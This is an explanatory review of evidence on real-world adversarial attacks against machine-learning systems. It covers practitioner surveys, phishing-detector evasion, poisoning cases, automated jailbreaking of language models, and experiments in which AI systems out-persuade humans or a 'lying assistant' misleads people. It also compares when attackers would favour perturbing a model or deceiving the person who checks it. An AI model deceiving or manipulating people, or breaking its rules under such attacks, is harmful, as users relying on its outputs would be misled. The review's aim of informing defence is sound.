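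Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners with an anonymous online form. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) had encountered a circumvention of an AI-based workflow, product or system, and eight of those 24 had encountered more than four. All 24 had the chance to describe what happened.

The table sorts their replies by attack route. A reply counts as altered input if a deployed model gave a wrong output because its input had been changed. It counts as deception only if the attack worked by making a person believe something false. The row for hidden instructions covers prompt injection.

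| Route | Replies |
|---|---|
| Altered input | 3 |
| Altered training data or labels | 2 |
| Ordinary security problem (stolen computing power, intercepted traffic, botnet) | 4 |
| Data breach, route unknown | 6 |
| Instructions hidden in content | 0 |
| Deception of a person | 0 |
| Too vague to sort | 9 |
| Total | 24 |

Grosse and colleagues count the first two rows as attacks on machine learning. Those rows cover five of the 139 participants, or 3.6%. If the participants were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%.

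Even the five reported attacks are doubtful. Three involved altered inputs. In two of these, driverless cars misread images and planned dangerous paths, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. In the third, job seekers used spam to work out the best strategy for their search. One of the two poisoning replies gave almost no detail. The other described employees of a partner company who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the work. These labellers were the attackers, so nobody exploited their trust or attention, but they could harm the model without technical skill.

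The count of zero for deception may be misleading. Any of the six data breaches could have started with a phishing email, but the descriptions are too short to tell. Someone who lost a password to a fake login page might also not have thought of that as a circumvention of an AI system. The count of zero for hidden instructions is weak evidence about the present, because the survey predates ChatGPT and most of the products in which a language model reads text from strangers.

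### What practitioners count as an attack

Grosse and colleagues asked participants about their most pressing security challenges before naming any attack, then sorted the answers by theme. Data problems came up 52 times, ordinary security problems such as access control 35 times, and attacks specific to machine learning 21 times. Of the participants, 17.2% thought an attack on their AI systems within a year was likely or very likely.

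Participants also disagreed about what an attack is. Six thought evasion mattered but saw it as a malfunction rather than a security problem. One of them suggested it might be overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples too closely to handle new ones. Another participant, answering a question about privacy attacks, mentioned users who tested which comments triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared their findings. This is evasion by trial and error, but the five attacks do not include it because they came only from the question about circumventions.

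To check the ratings, the researchers included an invented threat in which altered training data deletes the model. Some participants were highly concerned about it, but overall the group rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks. The ratings are therefore somewhat informative, but part of the stated concern probably reflects how alarming a description sounds.

Participants who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were more worried about the real attacks, but had not encountered significantly more circumventions (p = 0.15). Participants who had encountered more circumventions tended to work in organisations with more safeguards (p = 0.012). Organisations may add safeguards after an attack, or safeguards such as incident response may help them notice attacks that others miss, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

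Five participants dismissed poisoning because people check their training data. Clean-label poisoning is designed to get past exactly this kind of check.

### How much access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 participants for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023; published at USENIX Security 2024). The participants, 201 of whom answered every question, reported whether third parties could see or change their training data, model, inputs and outputs.

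Only 4.1% gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires. Without the need for access to the model, the share rose to 34.6%. Many black-box attacks also need repeated queries, and the researchers compared the number that companies allow with the number that published attacks need:

| Queries allowed | Participants | Published black-box attacks needing this many |
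|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | not applicable |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | not applicable |
| No answer | 19.1% | not applicable |

Most published attacks need a number of queries in the range that companies reported least often as their limit, apart from the very highest limits. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on every system with a higher limit or none, so it could run on about 24% of the systems (7.4 + 1.1 + 15.6). An attack that needs only a few queries could run on up to 44%.

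Of 16 poisoning papers that the researchers compared, 13 assume that the attacker can change 10% to 30% of the training data. In practice, 30.3% of participants took none of their training data from public sources and another 20.4% took less than 10%, so an outsider would rarely be able to change that much.

The survey measures which attacks are possible, not which ones happen. It covers only the access that practitioners know about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be larger. They did not invite people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about systems that could follow hidden instructions.

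Their questions also concern access to models and data more than the people who read the outputs, though two answers are relevant to those people. About 38% of participants relied on a subject expert, who might notice an implausible input or output. But 35.8% needed results in real time, which leaves little chance for anyone to review each output.

### Interviews and surveys since then

Later studies add little about how often attacks occur. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people for a 2023 study. They found that practitioners are unaware of these attacks largely because they have had little contact with the subject or its tools, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026).

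Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals in security or machine learning, and five (42%) said they had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. With so few respondents, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 68%. The figure also isn't comparable with the 17.3% from 2022, which covers circumventions that happened rather than weaknesses that someone could exploit.

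The evidence is older than its publication date suggests, since the researchers recruited some of the professionals at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. They recruited the rest through a university's alumni board. The academic group was 15 students who tried two security puzzles, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot's training data. The students answered different questions from the professionals, so the study is better evidence about teaching than about differences between industry and academia.

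### What a survey can't detect

An attack appears in a survey only if somebody noticed it, recognised it as an attack and was willing to report it:

reported share = share attacked × P(noticed) × P(recognised and reported, given noticed)

Suppose attackers had fooled a model at 20% of organisations, staff noticed a quarter of these attacks, and 70% of those who noticed one reported it. The survey rate would then be 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.70 = 3.5%, almost the same as the 3.6% from 2022. A true rate of 4% with nearly perfect detection would give a similar result, so the survey result is consistent with both cases.

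Practitioners don't seem to know how good their detection is. In their survey of 271 people, Grosse and colleagues asked how detectable attacks were on a scale of 1 to 100. They discarded the answers because the responses were distributed as random guesses would be, centred on 50 with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75.

Self-selection can bias the result in either direction. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly from online communities, including one for an adversarial robustness library, where people interested in attacks are likely to gather. But nine people declined to take part because they felt they knew too little or that the topic was irrelevant to them, and one declined for confidentiality reasons. Up to 35 participants may have been academics without industry experience, who had less opportunity to encounter an attack. If none of them had encountered one, the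 share of the other 104 who had would be 23% instead of 17.3%.

### What evasive phishing pages did

A company's own data can reveal attacks that its staff would never mention in a survey. For one of their three case studies, Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a working deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts had to judge by hand. At one minute per page, that is 150 hours of work, or about a month for one analyst.

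Apruzzese and colleagues examined why the detector had trouble with these pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked at a small subset of the rest and found low-effort tactics that phishers have used for decades.

The researchers found no evidence that any attacker had computed a gradient, which a white-box attacker uses to work out in which direction to change each input value. Two of them later identified 11 evasion tactics that phishers use, according to Robust Intelligence's page for the 2023 talk *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*

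This is good evidence that simple changes can cause trouble for a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses optimisation.

Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of only 100 evasive pages. Even if those were a random sample and none involved gradients, the true share of evasive pages that do could still be as high as 3%.

A computed perturbation may also be hard to recognise by eye. The researchers acknowledge this and call for forensic methods that could identify such attacks. They write on their conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients after all, but that nobody can prove it yet.

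The queue also leaves out the most successful attacks. The detector that Draganovic and colleagues describe blocks pages that look very similar to a brand's site but aren't genuine, lets through pages with little similarity, and sends only those in between to an analyst. A page that evades the detector completely gets a low similarity score and never reaches the queue. If the detector in the case study works the same way, the 9,000 pages are attacks that only partly evaded detection.

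Most of the pages that Draganovic and colleagues received from such a queue were poorly made, and the researchers expected most people to find them suspicious. Even pages that people can easily spot can therefore use up analysts' time.

### What the attacker can learn from the system

The other two case studies help explain why real attackers might not bother with optimisation. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The first layers stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, so few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Because the verdict draws on several layers and is delayed, a spammer may not know what triggered a block, or even that a model was involved. Without that feedback, a black-box attack has little information to guide it.

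The third case study is a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by counting queries, but these results suggest that a phisher in a hurry might prefer the method with more queries.

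### What public records contain

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI systems, and found no incident that came from an adversarial example or a gradient calculation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites this 2022 finding to argue that gradient-based attacks are impractical in that setting, but it doesn't add a new search.

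MITRE's ATLAS catalogue also contains case studies. One, republished by PromptRiskDB, a website on AI threats, concerns phishing pages and a detection system. Other components of the system identified the pages, so the attack failed overall. The case's final steps, phishing and harm to users, describe only what could follow if the evasion succeeded. Anyone who counts cases by their listed impact would record a harm that is not reported to have occurred.

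Larger collections of phishing pages contain more cases but the same kinds of tactics. Ji et al. (2024) tested six visual-similarity detectors on more than 450,000 real phishing sites and found them less effective than expected. Their analysis of the failures suggests that some attackers target the detection system directly, while others use fairly simple strategies. For example, leaving out the logo defeats a detector that needs it to identify the brand. Under the counting rule above, this is an altered input, although making it requires no algorithm.

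Some attacks avoid the model altogether by combining an ordinary web technique with the deception of a person. One such technique is cloaking, in which a site hides its real content from automated visitors. A cloaked page does not need to fool the detector, because the detector never receives the content shown to the victim. Boulila and colleagues had to build a tool that overcomes cloaking to study phishing emails that had passed every filter.

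Poisoning can also be simple. Kakkad and colleagues describe a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Within 24 hours of its launch, it was posting harmful tweets because users had sent it harmful tweets. The attackers only had to talk to the chatbot and needed no knowledge of the model.

None of these sources gives the total number of attacks for each route, and adding up their cases would not produce one. The phishing collections contain hundreds of thousands of pages because phishing is common and easy to collect, while the two poisoning cases in the 2022 survey come from people who happened to answer a questionnaire. The records can show that a route works in practice, but not what share of all attacks use it.

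### Why records undercount and overcount

Records miss attacks on both models and people, but for different reasons. The victim of an invisible perturbation has little reason to investigate and may record the wrong output as an ordinary model error. An attack on a person's trust may leave even less evidence. If a clerk approves a bad payment because an AI assistant explained it persuasively, the company will probably record a clerk's mistake. If the clerk loses a password to a phishing page, the company will record it as phishing, and the incident may never reach a database of AI incidents.

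Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Draganovic and colleagues had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they received any pages, and they refer to the company only as "Sigma". The companies that share data may differ from those that don't, for example because they have staff who study attacks.

Other biases inflate the count. Participants may report accidents as attacks, as with the driverless cars, and catalogues may list harms that could have happened alongside ones that did. Novel attacks attract more attention than routine ones, so one clever perturbation may get more coverage than thousands of crude phishing pages. Security companies have a commercial interest in making threats look common. The same event can also appear in several records under different names, so adding up the records will count it more than once.

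These biases affect the two routes differently, so they don't cancel out. User reports miss attacks that deceive everyone. Research papers overrepresent perturbations, because an algorithm can produce them in large numbers and measure their success. A comparison of the two routes based on either source alone would mostly reflect how the cases were collected.

### Approval requests as a record of attention

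Logs of approval requests avoid part of this problem, because they can include every decision, not only those that someone chose to report. Some AI agents ask for the user's approval before taking certain actions, such as editing a file or sending a message. The approval rate is the share of these requests that the user accepts. It depends mostly on how many requests deserve approval, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that the user is inattentive.

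Two hypothetical users each receive 1,000 requests, five of them harmful. One reads each request and refuses four of the harmful ones and 20 harmless ones. The other pays no attention and refuses 24 at random. Both approve 97.6% of requests, but the attentive user approves only one of the five harmful requests, while the inattentive user approves nearly all of them on average.

To tell these users apart, an operator needs two refusal rates, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones. These correspond to the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in the perception experiments. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so even a large log may contain too few to estimate the first rate. Operators could add safe test requests that a careful user should refuse, much as companies send their staff simulated phishing emails. But users who know about the tests will probably read more carefully,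 and the results will overstate their everyday attention.

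## Which kind of attack is more practical

Surveys and incident records can't show how often attackers use each route, so a comparison has to start with what each attack requires and achieves. An attack is practical if someone with ordinary means can carry it out, get the decision they want and do it again. This definition gives seven criteria: the access and knowledge an attacker needs, the cost and skill, the success rate at the final decision, reliability when repeated, scale, the risk of detection, and how easily the defender can fix the weakness.

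### The case that perturbations matter little

Most papers on defences against perturbations give the attacker a randomly chosen input, allow changes only within a budget ε, and count the attack as successful if the model gets the altered input wrong. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real attackers face few of these limits. A spammer writes the whole message and can use any wording that still sells the product. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright software, because the viewers also want the stream to get through.

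Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product in which an attacker would need to change an input so slightly that people can't distinguish it from the original, and found none. They also examined the examples in other papers. A driver who alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it gains little, because a person may review the photograph and anyone wrongly fined can go to court. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

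Knocking over a sign also deprives the driver of its information, whereas a driver can still read a sign with stickers on it. The attack therefore works against both the model and the person, but it is conspicuous, and a road crew will put the sign back.

An attacker can also leave the input alone and wait for an ordinary error. Defences against perturbations often raise the ordinary error rate, which shortens the wait. They can also fail against other kinds of change. The best defence of the time for handwritten digits withstood small perturbations but failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues altered the background. Drawing a random line across the digit produced an error after a median of six attempts.

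Security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* that models run on ordinary computers, and that the software around them is easier to attack than the mathematics. An intruder who swaps the labels "stop" and "45 mph" makes the system misread those signs even if its classifier resists every perturbation. Schneier compares this to cryptography, where attackers mostly bypass the ciphers and exploit the systems that run them. If he is right, perturbations matter less, but attacks on people matter more only where the intruder gets in by deceiving someone.

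Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the question in terms of cost. Suppose attacks make up a share p of all inputs. A normal model is right on a share A of ordinary inputs and wrong on every attack. A robust model is less accurate by z, but equally accurate on ordinary and attacked inputs. If an attack costs the company as much as an ordinary error, the robust model is worth having only when:

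A × p > z

If a company's model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the company should give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy to make the model robust. This limit does not account for training, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model as for a standard one.

Measured accuracy losses can be far larger than one point. In Redgrave and Czajka's bird experiment, adversarial training lowered accuracy on untouched photographs from 76.9% to 60.7%. By the formula, attacks would have to make up 0.162 / 0.769 = 21% of inputs to justify the training. That threshold is too low, because it assumes the trained network is as accurate on attacked photographs as on untouched ones. The network got only 26.7% of attacked photographs right at a budget of 4/255, which raises the threshold to about 38%.

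The conclusion is much weaker when each attack causes a large loss. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a fraudulent loan can cost far more than an ordinary bad one, because the fraudster moves the money out of reach. If one attack costs as much as 100 ordinary errors, the 21% threshold falls to about 0.3%. They recommend auditing a random sample of predictions, which a company could use to check whether it is near such a threshold. If 1,000 audited predictions contain no attack, the true share of attacks is probably below 0.3%.

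Their paper's argument is more qualified than its title. They recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models many customers build on, and they expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest route for attackers if companies improve only their conventional security. They also consider evasion realistic for attackers with little or partial knowledge of the model, though this rating is based on their own judgement.

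### Where perturbations still pay

In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini urged researchers to attack real systems and named content filtering, malware detection and ad blocking as candidates. In all three, software usually decides without human review, so nobody is there to stop a wrong output. Carlini also notes in his slides that the usual limits on perturbation size don't matter for malware. This supports Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about the rules, though the model is still the target.

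Raff and colleagues review a case in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic fabricated images) to get past facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtain $77 million through false invoices. The images were not small perturbations of legitimate ones, so the case is better evidence that attacks on models are practical than that the methods in most research papers are.

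Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of their paper. He argued that the total number of errors usually matters less for security than whether errors are easy to find, repeat reliably and occur in many models at once. This is the best argument for taking perturbations seriously, because an attacker with a reliable algorithm can produce a new error whenever one is needed, instead of waiting for an ordinary error and having only one photograph that the model gets wrong.

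How often errors carry over between models is less clear. Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations usually fooled networks that had not been used to compute them. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with perfect knowledge. Most published sticker attacks failed on commercial cars.

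Even partial knowledge can be hard to get. In the hospital example, an employee hides an improper request for a patient's record. Even the weaker version of this attack relied on about 24,700 of the roughly 82,500 record requests made each week, but Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who worked every day would see about 140.

Researchers also disagree about the risk of detection. Schneier concedes that sending inputs to a model is much safer than breaking into a network, because the attacker uses the system as intended, and that it may scale better than hacking one computer at a time. Eykholt and colleagues found that the probing before most evasion attacks stands out clearly from ordinary use, so simple detection methods could stop existing attacks before they start, though not in every application. An attacker could avoid most of this exposure by practising on a different model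 and sending one finished input, but the attack would depend on the target model making the same error.

Repairing a model is difficult. According to Gilmer and colleagues, later work showed that 18 published defences were weaker than their papers had reported. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among the works cited by 16 overviews of the field. Zhang argues that demonstrating a weakness is often a laboratory exercise, while repairing it means changing a product without making it much worse. However, the ratio of 1.24 to 1 is modest and depends on which topics the overviews cover. Zhang also argues that researchers test attacks under favourable conditions, so attacks probably work less well than these papers report.

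Perturbations may also go unrecorded when victims take them for ordinary model errors, but that doesn't show that they are frequent.

### What limits attacks on people

An attacker can test a perturbation on a copy of the model but has no equivalent way to test an attack on a person. The closest substitute is a statistical model of how people decide, like the one Li and Yin used, and it makes many wrong predictions. People also differ a great deal, as the radiologists who examined altered mammograms did, so a trial on one person would reveal little about how the attack would affect another.

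People also learn if they get feedback, as the trivia teams did with their lying assistant, so a deception that worked on someone once may fail the next time. A perturbation that works on a model will usually work again if the model hasn't changed.

Recipients can also warn others. Suppose 5% of them report a suspicious email. With 100 recipients, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, and the organisation can then block the message for everyone. A large campaign makes both a click and a report almost certain, so its success depends largely on which comes first.

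Many measured effects are small or uneven, including those of attacks on easy-to-identify birds and of manipulated explanations. Small effects can still help an attacker who influences millions of decisions, but they are a poor basis for an attack that needs a particular person to make a particular mistake.

### How language models change the costs

Deceiving people used to take labour for each victim, while perturbations took expertise at the start and little effort afterwards. Language models have reduced the labour per victim, as the German university trial showed with its cheap personalised emails.

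Conversations take more labour than emails, and AI systems now hold them too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The preprint, first released in June 2026, came mainly from researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

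In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table shows how far each human group moved people's ratings, compared with a neutral chat about something else, and how much further the AI systems moved them:

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on ratings (points) | AI's lead (points) |
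|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best online workers from a tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they had about eight paid hours to prepare. Forty-three of them later trained with the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their own past conversations. In the next experiment, the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

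The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while trained debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over them disappeared. People were also poor judges of accuracy, as their sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation (correlation of 0.05).

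The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 professional fundraisers who earned £140 an hour. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, just over three times the fundraisers' 6.6 pence. A ten-minute conversation with a fundraiser cost about £23 in pay.

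These figures don't measure how often an attack would succeed. The policy questions had no right answer, nobody had to accept or reject a model's recommendation, and the participants were paid for their time. The set-up also slowed the human persuaders, who couldn't paste prepared text as a real fraudster would. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a persuasive attacker may still be unable to reach the victim, since platforms can require proof of identity.

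Both effects had also faded five to ten months later. The AI's fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' fell from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. This limits anyone who wants to change opinions before an election, but it matters less to a fraudster, who needs the victim's agreement only once.

Attacks on language models now take less effort too. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to make language models break their rules in 30 practice challenges. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the security company that runs the challenge platform. Users who automated at least part of an attack eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges, while those who worked only by hand solved 47.6%. About 2% of individual requests succeeded, so most of the success came from repetition.

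That gap probably overstates the benefit of automation. Users chose their own approach, and skilled, persistent users may have automated more often. The sorting rules also initially labelled any session of ten or fewer requests as manual, so someone who gave up after three tries would normally count as a manual failure. Successful manual attacks were often 5.2 times faster than automated ones on some creative challenges.

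In *AutoRISE* (2026), two automated runs that searched for successful attacks on language models cost a total of $116 and took about 15.4 hours. Testing the resulting attacks on another model then cost $1 to $3, though they may not work on it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives reasons for caution in comparing such runs with human attackers. Open contests attract many beginners, whose failures lower the human average, and automated methods may make orders of magnitude more attempts in the same time.

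Language models have probably helped attackers who deceive people more than those who perturb a model's inputs, because labour was the main cost of deceiving someone. The evidence is incomplete, though, since the cost figures for attacks on models come from prompts written to break a language model's rules, not from perturbed medical scans or road signs.

### The two kinds of attack side by side

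The table gives one or two measured findings for each criterion. Cells marked open have no finding that would support a fair comparison.

| Criterion | Attack on the model | Attack on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Access and knowledge | 4.1% of practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey gave outsiders access to both model and inputs; 34.6% when access to the model was not needed | An email address and some public information, in Czybik and colleagues' trial |
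| Cost and skill | $116 for two automated runs against language models, in *AutoRISE*; open for altered images | Less than 3 cents and about 45 seconds for each personalised email, in Czybik and colleagues' trial |
| Success at the final decision | 0.8% to 41% for altered logos, calculated from Hao and colleagues' results | 4% to 24% clicked a link, in Czybik and colleagues' trial |
| Reliability on repetition | Always worked in 2 of 30 combinations on commercial cars and never in the other 28, in Wang and colleagues' tests | Influence of a lying assistant fell over time, in *Learning to Lie* |
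| Scale | $1 to $3 to try attacks on another language model, in *AutoRISE* | 294 words per reply in under a second, in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments |
| Risk of detection | Probing stands out from ordinary use, according to Eykholt and colleagues; share of attacks caught in practice open | Open |
| Ease of repair | Training the model to resist cut ordinary accuracy from 76.9% to 60.7%, in Redgrave and Czajka's experiment | Arguments for the other answer cut over-reliance from 56.4% to 42.4%, in *Adjust for Trust* |

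Attacks on people need less access, and their cost is better documented. Tests on cars suggest that attacks on models are more reliable once they work, but finding one that works can be hard. Success rates at the final decision overlap so much that neither kind is clearly ahead. The rates also measure different things, since a visitor who believes a fake page may be closer to giving up a password than someone who has only clicked a link.

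### How the ranking depends on the person who checks

Much of the overlap comes from the person who checks the model's output. Let a be the share of the model's wrong outputs that this person accepts, and let b be the success rate of a deception that needs only the person. Suppose a perturbation fools the model 90% of the time. All the figures in this example are illustrative:

success of the perturbation = 0.9 × a

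success of the deception = b

The two attacks succeed equally often when a = b / 0.9, where a is the share of wrong outputs the person accepts and b is the success rate of attacking the person directly. If b is 10%, roughly the share of university staff who clicked on a personalised email, the perturbation succeeds more often when the person accepts more than 11% of wrong outputs.

The doctors in the diagnosis experiment fell on both sides of that threshold. When their trust in the assistant was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses they had at first disagreed with, compared with 8% when it was lower. At those rates, the perturbation would succeed 23% and 7% of the time, respectively. The better attack would therefore depend on how much the doctor trusted the assistant at the time. But doctors might accept errors caused by an attack more or less often than they accepted the random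 errors in that experiment.

In a fully automatic system, a is 1 and the perturbation succeeds 90% of the time. An attacker could still deceive someone elsewhere, such as an administrator, but the deception would have to work more than 90% of the time to do better.

The 90% is optimistic outside the laboratory. If m is the rate at which the attack fools the model, the break-even point becomes a = b / m. The table shows how often the person must accept wrong outputs for the perturbation to match the deception. The rate of 33% is the most that attackers with imperfect knowledge achieved in the tests Raff and colleagues cite, and 6.67% is the overall rate for stickers on commercial cars:

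| Model success rate (m) | Deception works 5% of the time | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 33% | 15% | 30% | 91% | never |
| 6.67% | 75% | never | never | never |

"Never" means that the perturbation does worse than the deception even if nobody checks the output. At the success rate measured on commercial cars, the perturbation always does worse than a deception that works one time in ten, so the model's resistance can matter as much as the person's attention.

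The break-even point also depends on what each attack costs. If a perturbation costs twice as much as a deception, an attacker with a fixed budget can make only half as many attempts, so a, the share of wrong outputs the person accepts, has to be twice as high for perturbation to break even. With m at 90% and b at 30%, a would have to be 67% instead of 33%.

A defender who improves only one of these rates may redirect the attacker to the other method. Suppose the model is wrong in 90% of perturbation attacks, staff accept 60% of wrong outputs, and staff fall for 20% of deceptions. The perturbation succeeds 54% of the time, so the attacker will choose it. If training cuts acceptance to 10%, the perturbation succeeds only 9% of the time, and the attacker will do better by writing to the staff. The attacker's best success rate falls from 54% to 20%, and further training in checking outputs will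 not lower it unless it also makes staff harder to deceive.
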